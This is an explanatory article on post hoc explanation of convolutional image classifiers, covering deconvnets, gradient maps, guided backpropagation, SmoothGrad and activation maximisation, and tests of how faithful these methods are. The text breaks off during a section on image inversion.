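# Post hoc explanation of convolutional networks: feature visualisation, heatmaps and their tests

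## What a convolutional network computes and what it means to explain one after training

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. It passes the image through layers of small numerical filters. Engineers choose the number and size of the filters in each layer, but the numbers inside them come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them over many labelled photographs until the scores agree with the labels. The Sobel filter, a three-by-three grid that picks out edges, dates from long before these networks. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) notes that engineers chose the Sobel values by hand, while a convolutional network learns its values from data.

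Nobody can tell what most of the learned filters do by reading the numbers in them. AlexNet, which made convolutional networks famous in 2012, has 60 million of these numbers. Two families of methods try to explain some of what such a network does after training. Feature visualisation shows what one part of the network responds to, and heatmaps show which parts of one image drove one output.

### ImageNet and its networks

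Much of this research relies on one collection of photographs, ImageNet. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories, with roughly 1.2 million training images. Some of the categories are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Contestants reported a top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among the network's five best guesses.

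Four networks from that contest recur in the literature on explanation. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three further layers that combine their results. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported a winning error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% figure came from averaging seven networks; a single network had an error of 18.2%. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described VGG-16 in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has sixteen layers, twice as many as AlexNet, and uses only three-by-three filters.

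GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, came out the same year. It has 22 layers but only one twelfth as many weights as AlexNet (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going Deeper with Convolutions*). Its building block, the Inception module, applies filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the results. The nine modules are labelled from 3a to 5b, which is why names like "mixed4a" appear in papers on visualisation. ResNet followed in 2015. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained versions up to 152 layers deep by having groups of layers learn a correction to their own input. An ensemble of these networks brought the error down to 3.57%.

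Transformers, which came from language processing and can relate distant parts of an image, have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). But convolution is still used where images must be processed quickly on cheap hardware. The YOLO family of object detectors began with a single pass through a convolutional network, according to *YOLO26* (2025), and its latest generation appeared in January 2026. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) tested that generation on detecting dead fish on fish farms. Neuroscientists also still use convolutional networks as models of the visual system, and *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reviews evidence that, with matched training, they fit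 brain recordings about as well as transformers do. The convolutional network VGG-16 was still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a contest between programs that try to prove properties of networks.

### The forward pass

The basic operation is multiplication followed by addition. Take a Sobel filter for vertical edges, and a patch of a grey image in which a bright stripe (brightness 10) runs down a dark background (brightness 0):

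```
filter          patch

-1   0   1      0   0  10  10   0   0
-2   0   2      0   0  10  10   0   0
-1   0   1      0   0  10  10   0   0
                0   0  10  10   0   0

feature map             after ReLU            after max pooling

40   40  -40  -40       40   40    0    0     40    0
40   40  -40  -40       40   40    0    0
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner of the patch, multiply each of its nine numbers by the pixel underneath, and add up the products. Only the right-hand column of the filter touches the stripe, so the sum is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. One pixel further to the right the sum is 40 again. At the next position the stripe lies under the left and middle columns, and the sum is −40. The grid of all these sums is the feature map. It is strongly positive where the image goes from dark to bright, strongly negative where it goes from bright to dark, and zero over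 any even surface. (Strictly this is correlation, since true convolution flips the filter first. Lecture slides from MIT carry an asterisk to that effect.)

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Here it removes the response to the right edge of the stripe. To detect that edge, a network has to learn a second filter with the signs reversed. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block, which reduces the map from eight numbers to two. These two numbers still indicate that a dark-to-bright edge lies somewhere on the left.

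A colour image has three values at every pixel, for red, green and blue, so each filter in the first layer has a grid of weights for each colour. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3. Each filter produces one feature map, or channel, and the next layer takes these maps as input, much as the first layer takes the three colours. A unit is either one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron in the layers at the end.

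The receptive field of a number is the region of the original image that can affect it. In the example, this region is 3 × 3 pixels for a number in the feature map and 4 × 4 for a number after pooling. Stacking layers widens it further. Two layers of 3 × 3 filters cover 5 × 5 pixels, and three cover 7 × 7. Simonyan and Zisserman preferred three such layers to a single layer of 7 × 7 filters because the stack needs 27*C*² weights instead of 49*C*² (where *C* is the number of channels) and applies ReLU three times instead of once. Units in the first layer have small receptive fields, so they can respond only to small patterns. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the usual progression from edges and simple textures to more complex patterns, and then to objects or parts of objects in the last convolutional layers.

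AlexNet and VGG-16 end in fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. The last of these layers has 1,000 neurons, one per category, and their outputs are the class scores, or logits. A function called softmax turns the scores *s* into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score drops from 1 to −2, the probability of the first class rises to 0.87, although its own score has not changed. The score is therefore usually more useful for finding out what counts as evidence for a class. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better images by maximising scores than by maximising probabilities. They were not certain why, but suggested that softmax might simply be hard to optimise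 through.

### Gradients: moving the weights or moving the image

The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into the output. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The first value in the feature map above, 40, has a slope of 2 with respect to the pixel under the filter's weight of 2, so brightening that pixel by 1 raises the value to 42. ReLU sets the values of −40 to zero. A small change in any pixel leaves these values negative before ReLU, so the slope after ReLU is zero.

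Backpropagation finds all these slopes in one sweep, working back from the output layer by layer and multiplying the slopes. An addition passes the gradient to all of its inputs, while a maximum passes it only to its largest input. Batra, in lecture slides at Georgia Tech, calls addition a "gradient distributor" and the maximum a "gradient router".

What the gradient is good for depends on which numbers one allows to move. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, write the rule for a weight *w* as

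$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

where *C* is the error on the training images and η is a small step size. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a refined version of this rule and went through their 1.2 million images about 90 times, which took two graphics cards five to six days. After training, one can do the reverse, holding the weights fixed and moving the pixels *x* of an image:

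$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here *a* is the activation of a chosen unit, and the sign is now a plus because the aim is to increase *a*. Repeating this step many times produces an image that excites the unit, a technique called activation maximisation. Displaying the slope of a class score with respect to every pixel, without changing the image, gives a gradient map, the most basic kind of heatmap.

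### Two questions about a trained network

Olah and colleagues use "feature visualisation" for work on what a unit responds to in general, and "attribution" for work on which parts of a particular image drove an output. Answering one question does not answer the other. Knowing that a unit responds to dog snouts does not establish whether it affected the output for a particular photograph, and a heatmap that highlights a dog's face does not show whether the fur or the eyes affected the output.

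For units in the first layer, the first question is easy to answer. Among patches of equal contrast, the one with the same pattern as the filter gives the largest sum, so printing the weights as a small colour picture is enough. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 of AlexNet's first-layer filters and found stripes at various angles and spacings, along with coloured blobs. The second-layer filters measure 5 × 5 × 48, and there is no natural way to print 48 channels as one colour picture. Their weights also apply to the outputs of other units, after ReLU and pooling, rather than to pixels. *OverFeat* (2013) shows the second-layer coefficients of a similar network. Some contain lines or edges and others are diffuse, so they give little indication of what the units detect.

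Even early layers can fail to represent edges. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the second layer of VGG-16, a network with filters only three pixels wide, had not learned to represent them. From the third layer on, at least one unit for each angle could often distinguish edges from noise with an accuracy of 90% or close to it.

Neuroscientists had faced the same difficulty with living cells. They showed an animal many patterns and recorded which one made a cell fire most, the cell's preferred stimulus. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the visual cortex of cats this way in papers published in 1959 and 1962, and Li, Johnson and Yeung (2018) begin the history of convolutional networks in their Stanford lecture with those papers. Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells, which respond to a feature in one place, from complex cells, which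 tolerate small shifts. Course notes from the University of Pisa name that distinction as an inspiration for convolutional networks. Qin and colleagues present the visualisation of artificial units as the same method applied to networks. It is easier on a computer because the experimenter can calculate which change to the image would raise the response.

### Post hoc explanation and interpretability by design

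High accuracy does not show that a model's predictions rest on good reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care first, it would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

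An explanation is post hoc when a separate procedure derives it from a trained network without changing the network. A model is interpretable by design when a person can read the steps by which it reaches an output. Lipton similarly distinguishes post hoc explanation from transparency, which he divides into three properties. A model has simulatability if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, which is impossible with 60 million weights. It has decomposability if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance a proof that it will arrive at a unique solution, and deep networks lack that too. No type of model has these properties automatically, and Lipton notes that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also says that the division between post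 hoc explanation and transparency is not absolute. Feature visualisation is a post hoc procedure, but it looks for decomposability because it seeks a meaning for each unit.

Researchers disagree about whether to explain networks after training or to build interpretable models instead. Post hoc methods work on existing networks and don't reduce their accuracy, but their explanations can look plausible without being faithful to what the network computes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds few cases in which post hoc explanations are consistently faithful, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design. Lipton, who warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different heatmap, asked only that anyone offering a post hoc explanation say what it is for and show evidence that it serves that purpose.

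## The 2013 ImageNet studies: tracing a unit's activity back to pixels

Printing a filter as a small colour picture works only for the first layer of a network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started from a unit's response to a real photograph and traced it back to the pixels that had caused it. A month later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used ordinary backpropagation to find the pixels that most affected a class score. Both teams worked with networks much like AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. Their calculations are nearly identical. The main difference is how they treat the ReLU on the backward pass, which affects how far anyone can trust the pictures.

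### From a feature map back to the image

Zeiler and Fergus ran the filters and pooling regions of a trained network in reverse, from features to pixels, and called the result a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. Zeiler and others had proposed such networks in 2011 as a way to learn features without labels, but here the deconvnet does no learning and is used only to probe the trained network.

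The procedure starts with a forward pass on one image. The experimenter chooses one activation, a single number in one feature map, and sets every other number in that layer to zero. Three operations then carry it down a layer. The first is unpooling. Max pooling cannot be reversed exactly, so during the forward pass the program records the position of the largest number in each block. Zeiler and Fergus called these records "switches". On the way back, each value returns to its recorded position, and the rest of the block stays at zero. The second operation is rectification, which applies ReLU again because Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed maps, like the feature maps, to have no negative numbers. Finally, the deconvnet applies the transposed filters, which in practice are the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally. This places a copy of the original filter, multiplied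 by the activation, on the layer below. The three operations repeat until they reach the pixels.

The Sobel example from the previous section can serve as a small case. There the filter, ReLU and pooling reduced a patch with a bright stripe to two numbers, 40 and 0. Take the 40. All four numbers in its block were 40, so suppose the switch points to the top left one. Unpooling puts 40 in that position, rectification changes nothing, and the filter leaves this stamp on the patch:

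```
-40    0   40    0    0    0
-80    0   80    0    0    0
-40    0   40    0    0    0
  0    0    0    0    0    0
```

The stamp is dark on the left and bright on the right, and it sits where the stripe begins. The other edge of the stripe is missing because it didn't contribute to this number. In a deep network, thousands of these stamps overlap and add up to more complicated shapes.

Because the switches come from one particular photograph, the result looks like a piece of that photograph, with the parts that contributed most standing out. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) later pointed out in *Striving for Simplicity* that the picture depends on the image as well as the unit, and so does not directly show what the unit has learned. Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledged that the method shows only one activation at a time and does not show what the units in a layer do jointly.

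### The nine strongest activations

A single photograph is weak evidence of what a unit responds to in general. Zeiler and Fergus therefore took a random selection of feature maps and searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for each map's nine strongest activations. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and printed the projections beside the corresponding image patches. If the projections share a structure while the patches differ, that structure is a good candidate for what excites the unit.

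In layer 2 the projections showed corners and combinations of edges with colours. Layer 3 contained textures, such as mesh patterns, and printed text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses. The image patches for one layer 5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections left out the foreground objects and kept the grass behind them, which gave information that the patches alone did not. Covering the part of a photograph that a projection showed made the corresponding map's activity drop sharply.

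Zeiler and Fergus also repeated the projections at intervals during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper ones took 40 to 50 passes to develop. This suggested that stopping training early would mainly keep the complex features from developing.

The most practical use came when Zeiler and Fergus examined AlexNet itself. They first rebuilt it to the published specification and got a top-5 validation error of 18.1%, within 0.1 points of the original. Its first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between, and some were "dead". The second layer showed aliasing, the false regular patterns that appear when an image is sampled too sparsely (as can happen with a striped shirt on television). They attributed the aliasing to the stride. AlexNet moves its first-layer filters across the image four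 pixels at a time, so it skips positions. They cut the stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels. The new first layer had fewer dead filters, the aliasing disappeared from the second, and the top-5 error of a single network fell to 16.5%.

This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because the pictures suggested a fault and a network without it made fewer errors. But some of the 1.6-point improvement may come from another change. AlexNet left out many of the connections in layers 3 to 5 to reduce communication between its two graphics cards, and Zeiler and Fergus restored them in the new network. Widening the same three layers later reduced the error by another half point, to 16.0%.

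### The gradient of a class score

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of one image by their influence on one class score. For a linear model this is easy. If the score of class *c* for an image *I* is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

then each pixel has one weight in $w_c$, and the size of that weight is the pixel's importance. A convolutional network is far from linear. Close to a given image $I_0$, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates any smooth function by a linear one:

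$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^{\top}(I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector *w* is the gradient of the class score. Suppose an image had two pixels and *w* came out as (0.5, −2). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 would raise the score by about 0.05, and brightening the second by the same amount would lower it by about 0.2. The second pixel has more influence, even though its influence is negative. Simonyan and colleagues therefore took absolute values. A colour image has three slopes per pixel, and they kept the largest:

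$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| w_{ijk} \right|$$

Here *i* and *j* give the position of the pixel and *k* its colour. The grid *M* is the gradient map. (The same work also used the gradient to synthesise images that represent a whole class.)

Dropping the sign of the slopes loses information, but the sign is hard to interpret in photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background tends to have negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". They add that the sign is more useful for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard dataset.

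The idea predates its use on convolutional networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that data point. In one example, a classifier distinguished handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 × 16 pixels. Because it did not output probabilities, they fitted a second classifier to imitate it and took the second classifier's gradient. The two classifiers disagreed on 2% of the test images. For many of the twos, the gradient marked the missing strokes that would have turned the digit into an eight.

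They also explained a model that predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations, and they could check these explanations against known chemistry. They represented each of 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 substructures. Ten of those substructures were already known to cause mutations, and nine of them had positive gradients on the test compounds. One of the ten, the epoxide group, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it, and chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to its effect. This kind of check isn't possible with photographs, because nobody has an independent list of the pixels a network ought to use.

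Baehrens and colleagues also noticed a weakness. In the middle of a cluster of similar data points, the probability is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and explains nothing. Networks have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of explanation methods, calls it saturation and notes that a feature can change a prediction substantially yet get a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat. A dark area in a gradient map therefore means that small changes there would not affect the score, but the area may still have been relevant.

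Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet contest, which required programs to name an object and draw a box around it. The brightest spots of a gradient map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head, so a box around them could be too small. They therefore used the colours of the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and those of the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background. GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, then divided the whole image into foreground and background by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the network's five best guesses.

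The top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from images with boxes drawn on them. Simonyan and colleagues had used only class labels, but they still improved on the 50.0% error of their fully supervised entry from the year before. Gradient maps contain information about where objects are. But the boxes also depended heavily on GraphCut, and a correct box does not show that the network used the pixels inside it in the way the map indicates.

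### Three rules for the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues also compared their method with the deconvnet layer by layer. At a convolutional layer, backpropagation applies the flipped filter to the signal from above, as the deconvnet does. At a max pooling layer, it sends the signal only to the position that held the maximum, as the deconvnet does with its switches. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. Let *X* be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and *R* the signal that arrives from above on the way back. Backpropagation lets *R* through where *X* was positive, whereas the deconvnet lets *R* through where *R* itself is positive.

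Springenberg and colleagues added a third method in 2014, guided backpropagation, which applies both conditions at once. Take three ReLUs with forward values of (−1, 2, 3) and a backward signal of (4, −5, 6):

| Method | Lets the signal through where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the forward value is positive | (0, −5, 6) |
| Deconvnet | the backward signal is positive | (4, 0, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 6) |

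The first ReLU was inactive, so its true slope is 0, but the deconvnet still passes on a 4. The second ReLU was active, and raising its output would lower the class score. Both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard this evidence against the class. Only the first row is a derivative of anything in the network. Springenberg and colleagues wrote that the other two methods compute an "imputed version" of the gradient.

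Zeiler and Fergus had also tried the gradient's rule. In a footnote to the 2014 conference version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they report that it produced much less clear pictures, so they kept their own rule. They also note in that version that the deconvnet skips a step in the forward pass that evens out contrast, a smaller difference that Simonyan and colleagues had left out.

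Springenberg and colleagues introduced a new rule, guided backpropagation, because their network had no max pooling and instead used convolutions with a stride of 2 to shrink the feature maps. With fewer than 10 million weights, the network made about as many errors on ImageNet as AlexNet. Without pooling there are no switches, so the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure in the higher layers, but guided backpropagation still gave sharp pictures. To compare the methods fairly, they replaced the strides in the finished network with max pooling. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without pooling, and it gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet on a network that had contained max pooling from the start.

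Cleaner maps are not necessarily more faithful. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and computed the gradient, deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps for the highest class score, then for other classes picked at random. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class. The other two showed almost the same picture of the cat every time, so they could hardly be showing the evidence for "tabby".

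Nie and colleagues explained this with a simple network of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. The filters that respond to a patch of the image are those that resemble it at least slightly. Guided backpropagation adds up copies of just these filters, all with positive weights because it discards the negative ones. Since the copies all resemble the patch, their sum approaches the patch itself, whatever the class. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough to recover the image closely. The true gradient keeps both positive and negative weights, and when the weights are random the sum is noise. The deconvnet also gives noise in this simple network, but once Nie and colleagues added max pooling it behaved like guided backpropagation, because the switches mostly point to units that were active. That fits the deconvnet's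 failure in the network without pooling. Later researchers also found that replacing a trained network's weights with random ones hardly changes the output of guided backpropagation.

The experiment with the tabby concerned class scores, while Zeiler and Fergus had mostly projected units in the convolutional layers. The redesigned network's lower error gave their diagnosis of AlexNet some independent support. But the noisy gradient map is the best of the three for explaining why a network chose one class over another.

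### Noise in gradient maps

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook from September, still teaches the gradient map and warns that it tends to be noisy. For a photograph of a gazelle, Smilkov and colleagues got a cloud of bright specks that only roughly matched the animal. They considered two explanations. The network might really depend on pixels scattered across the image, in which case the map would be noisy but correct. Or the slope at a single point might be a poor measure of importance, because slopes can change abruptly from one point to the next.

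The function *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*) shows how the second could happen. It stays within 0.01 of the straight line *y* = *x*, and on a graph the two would look the same. But its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000*x*), varies between −9 and 11, so measuring it at a single point would reveal almost nothing about the general trend.

Smilkov and colleagues found such swings in a real network. They moved from one image to a slightly noisier copy in small steps. No person could tell the two apart, and the network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the slopes for the colours of a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the image several times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

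$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the one-variable example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 brings the average slope back to almost exactly 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommended a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025) still applied SmoothGrad with similar settings, using 5% to 20% noise and about 50 samples.

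The evidence for SmoothGrad in 2017 was visual. Its inventors inspected 200 random images and found the maps more coherent than plain gradient maps. In photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they judged that SmoothGrad separated the two better than the other methods did. They said they had no ground truth to measure against. Guided backpropagation had also been preferred for how its maps looked, so it remained unclear whether SmoothGrad removes an error or hides something real.

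According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, averaging the signed gradients in SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of the network's average output over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad is therefore faithful to a smoothed version of the network. Whether it is also faithful to the original network depends on how much the smoothing changes the network's output.

The choice of σ matters as well. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, broke the network's output down into slow and fast ripples, according to how quickly it varies as a pixel's value changes. Taking a gradient amplifies each ripple in proportion to its frequency ω, as with the sine above, while adding noise suppresses the fast ones. For a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, the two effects together weight each frequency by

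$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

This weight is largest at a frequency proportional to 1/σ, so doubling the noise halves that frequency. Maps of the same prediction made with different noise levels therefore emphasise different frequencies, and Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that such maps can contradict each other. A user who adjusts σ until the map looks right can easily end up with the explanation they expected. The proposed remedies are to calculate σ and to combine maps from many noise levels.

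SmoothGrad can also introduce errors. A white pixel already has the maximum valid value, and noise pushes it past that about half the time, so some of the averaged maps come from images with invalid pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) put the share of such out-of-range noise as high as 12.6% and found some of it in almost every SmoothGrad map. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (April 2026), a paper on weather forecasting, reported that noise in a convolutional network's input shifts the map's features sideways, which would mean that a plain average blurs them.

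In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) traced much of the fast rippling to the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp corner. They trained networks that differed only in how much that corner was rounded, and measured the fine grain in the gradient maps. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the grain score was 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with strongly rounded ones. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's score to 0.286, but only by moving away from the network's true gradient, a difference they call the explanation gap. In the rounded network, SmoothGrad had almost no grain left to remove. They conclude that the grain reflects a real sensitivity of the network to fine detail, which is close to the first explanation of 2017.

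The way a network shrinks its feature maps also adds grain to its gradients. In a small example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves over an image in steps of two pixels, and its outputs are summed. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient is 1 for three pixels in each block of four and −1 for the fourth. This regular pattern covers the map even if the image is blank. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the grain in a ResNet's gradients increased sharply at each max pooling layer. The same happened in an untrained copy, so training cannot be the cause. Replacing max pooling with averaging reduced the effect.

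Muzellec and colleagues regard the grain as an artefact and filter it out. The filtered gradient still predicted the effect of small changes to the image nearly as well as the original, and the filtered maps scored higher on tests that delete or insert pixels in order of importance. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues warn that such smoothing can distort the network's behaviour in unknown ways. Both can be right. The derivative is exact, and the specks do mark pixels where a tiny change would move the score, but someone who asks why the network saw a gazelle is rarely asking about tiny changes. Rounding off the ReLU avoids the dilemma because it makes the plain gradient cleaner without smoothing, but it requires training a new network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

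## GoogLeNet: synthesising images that excite a chosen unit

Gradient maps and deconvnet projections both begin with a photograph and show which parts of it affect a unit's response or a class score. Activation maximisation instead starts from random noise and changes the pixels until a chosen unit responds strongly. In 2017 Olah and colleagues used it to make images for every channel of GoogLeNet. Without precautions, the method produces images that excite the unit but look like static, and most research on it since 2009 has aimed at preventing this. The precautions have also made it harder to tell which parts of an image come from the network.

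### From noise to an image

At each step, the program calculates the slope of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel and adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

The response of the Sobel filter from the first section, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum of nine pixels, so the slopes are the nine weights, whatever the image. Every step adds a faint copy of the filter to the noise, and the patch gradually becomes dark on the left and bright on the right. More contrast always increases the sum, so the search never ends without some limit on the image.

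In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method and set such a limit by rescaling the image after every step to the average norm (overall size) of the training images. For a unit in a higher layer, the search could end at a different local peak each time, so they tried nine random starts per unit. To their surprise, most led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. Their networks were small, were not convolutional, and worked on handwritten digits and patches of 12 × 12 pixels, so these results may not hold for a network like GoogLeNet.

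It is simpler to search a dataset for the photographs that excite a unit most, as Zeiler and Fergus later did. Erhan and colleagues objected that it is unclear how many photographs to keep and what they have in common. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. If the photograph excites a unit, the grass may or may not have contributed, whereas grass that appears in an image synthesised from scratch probably matters to the unit.

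### Choosing what to maximise

Later methods mostly replaced the fixed norm with a penalty:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation, *R*(*x*) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Any number that the network computes can take the place of *a*. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes five targets:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
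|---|---|
| Neuron | one number in one feature map |
| Channel | a whole feature map |
| Layer | the squares of all activations in a layer |
| Class score | the output for a class before the softmax |
| Class probability | the output for a class after the softmax |

Most of the GoogLeNet images were synthesised to excite a channel. Simonyan and colleagues had used class scores as the target in 2013, when they first applied the method to an ImageNet network. They started from a blank image, penalised the sum of the squared pixel values and added the average training image to the result. They preferred class scores to class probabilities because a class's probability can rise while its score stays the same. They also tried probabilities, but the images were poorer.

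Olah and colleagues suspected that the softmax was hard to optimise through, so they tried a standard reformulation that has the same maximum and is usually easier to optimise. It seemed no better, which counts somewhat against their suspicion. The preference for scores has lasted, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still chose them in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, for the reason Simonyan and colleagues gave. The drawback of maximising one class's score is that the scores of other classes can rise too.

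The layer target became famous as DeepDream. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, June 2015) started from photographs instead of noise and amplified whatever a layer had already detected. The squares in the table have this effect because the slope of *a*² is 2*a*, so the strongest activations get the strongest push. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each step made it more like a bird and strengthened the layer's response, until a detailed bird appeared. Low layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while high layers added whole animals or pagodas. Google released the code, and according to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) it "grew into a small art movement".

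*Inceptionism* also reports a result that is more useful for explanation. The images synthesised from noise for the class "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected that none of the training images showed a dumbbell without one. The synthesised images revealed the arm as a shortcut without anyone having to guess at it beforehand.

### Why the images fill with noise

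Without a penalty, the search produces a dense, fine-grained pattern, and tuning the step size does not help. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they name the checkerboard grain that pooling and strides put into gradients as an important part of the cause. Activation maximisation adds this grain to the image at every step, whereas a gradient map contains it only once. The patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of tiny changes that people can't see.

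The noise excites the unit, so it is a true finding about the network, but it doesn't help explain how the unit responds to photographs, which is what most people want to know. Researchers have tried three main ways of keeping the search close to photographs, and each can add features of its own to the image.

The first is to penalise fine detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a penalty called total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

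$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}$$

Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 10 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, the penalty is 10 whether the rise takes one step or two equal ones. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the abrupt edge and 50 for the gradual one, which pushes the search towards blurrier images. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their images, while β = 2 removed the spikes but washed out the picture. Blurring the image after every step, another common remedy, has the same weakness. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* combined several such measures in 2015 to get clearer images. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges reduces the blurring, though a picture may still look soft because of the penalty.

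Mahendran and Vedaldi had a different aim, called inversion. They took a layer's activations $\Phi_0$ for a photograph and searched for an image that produced the same ones:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

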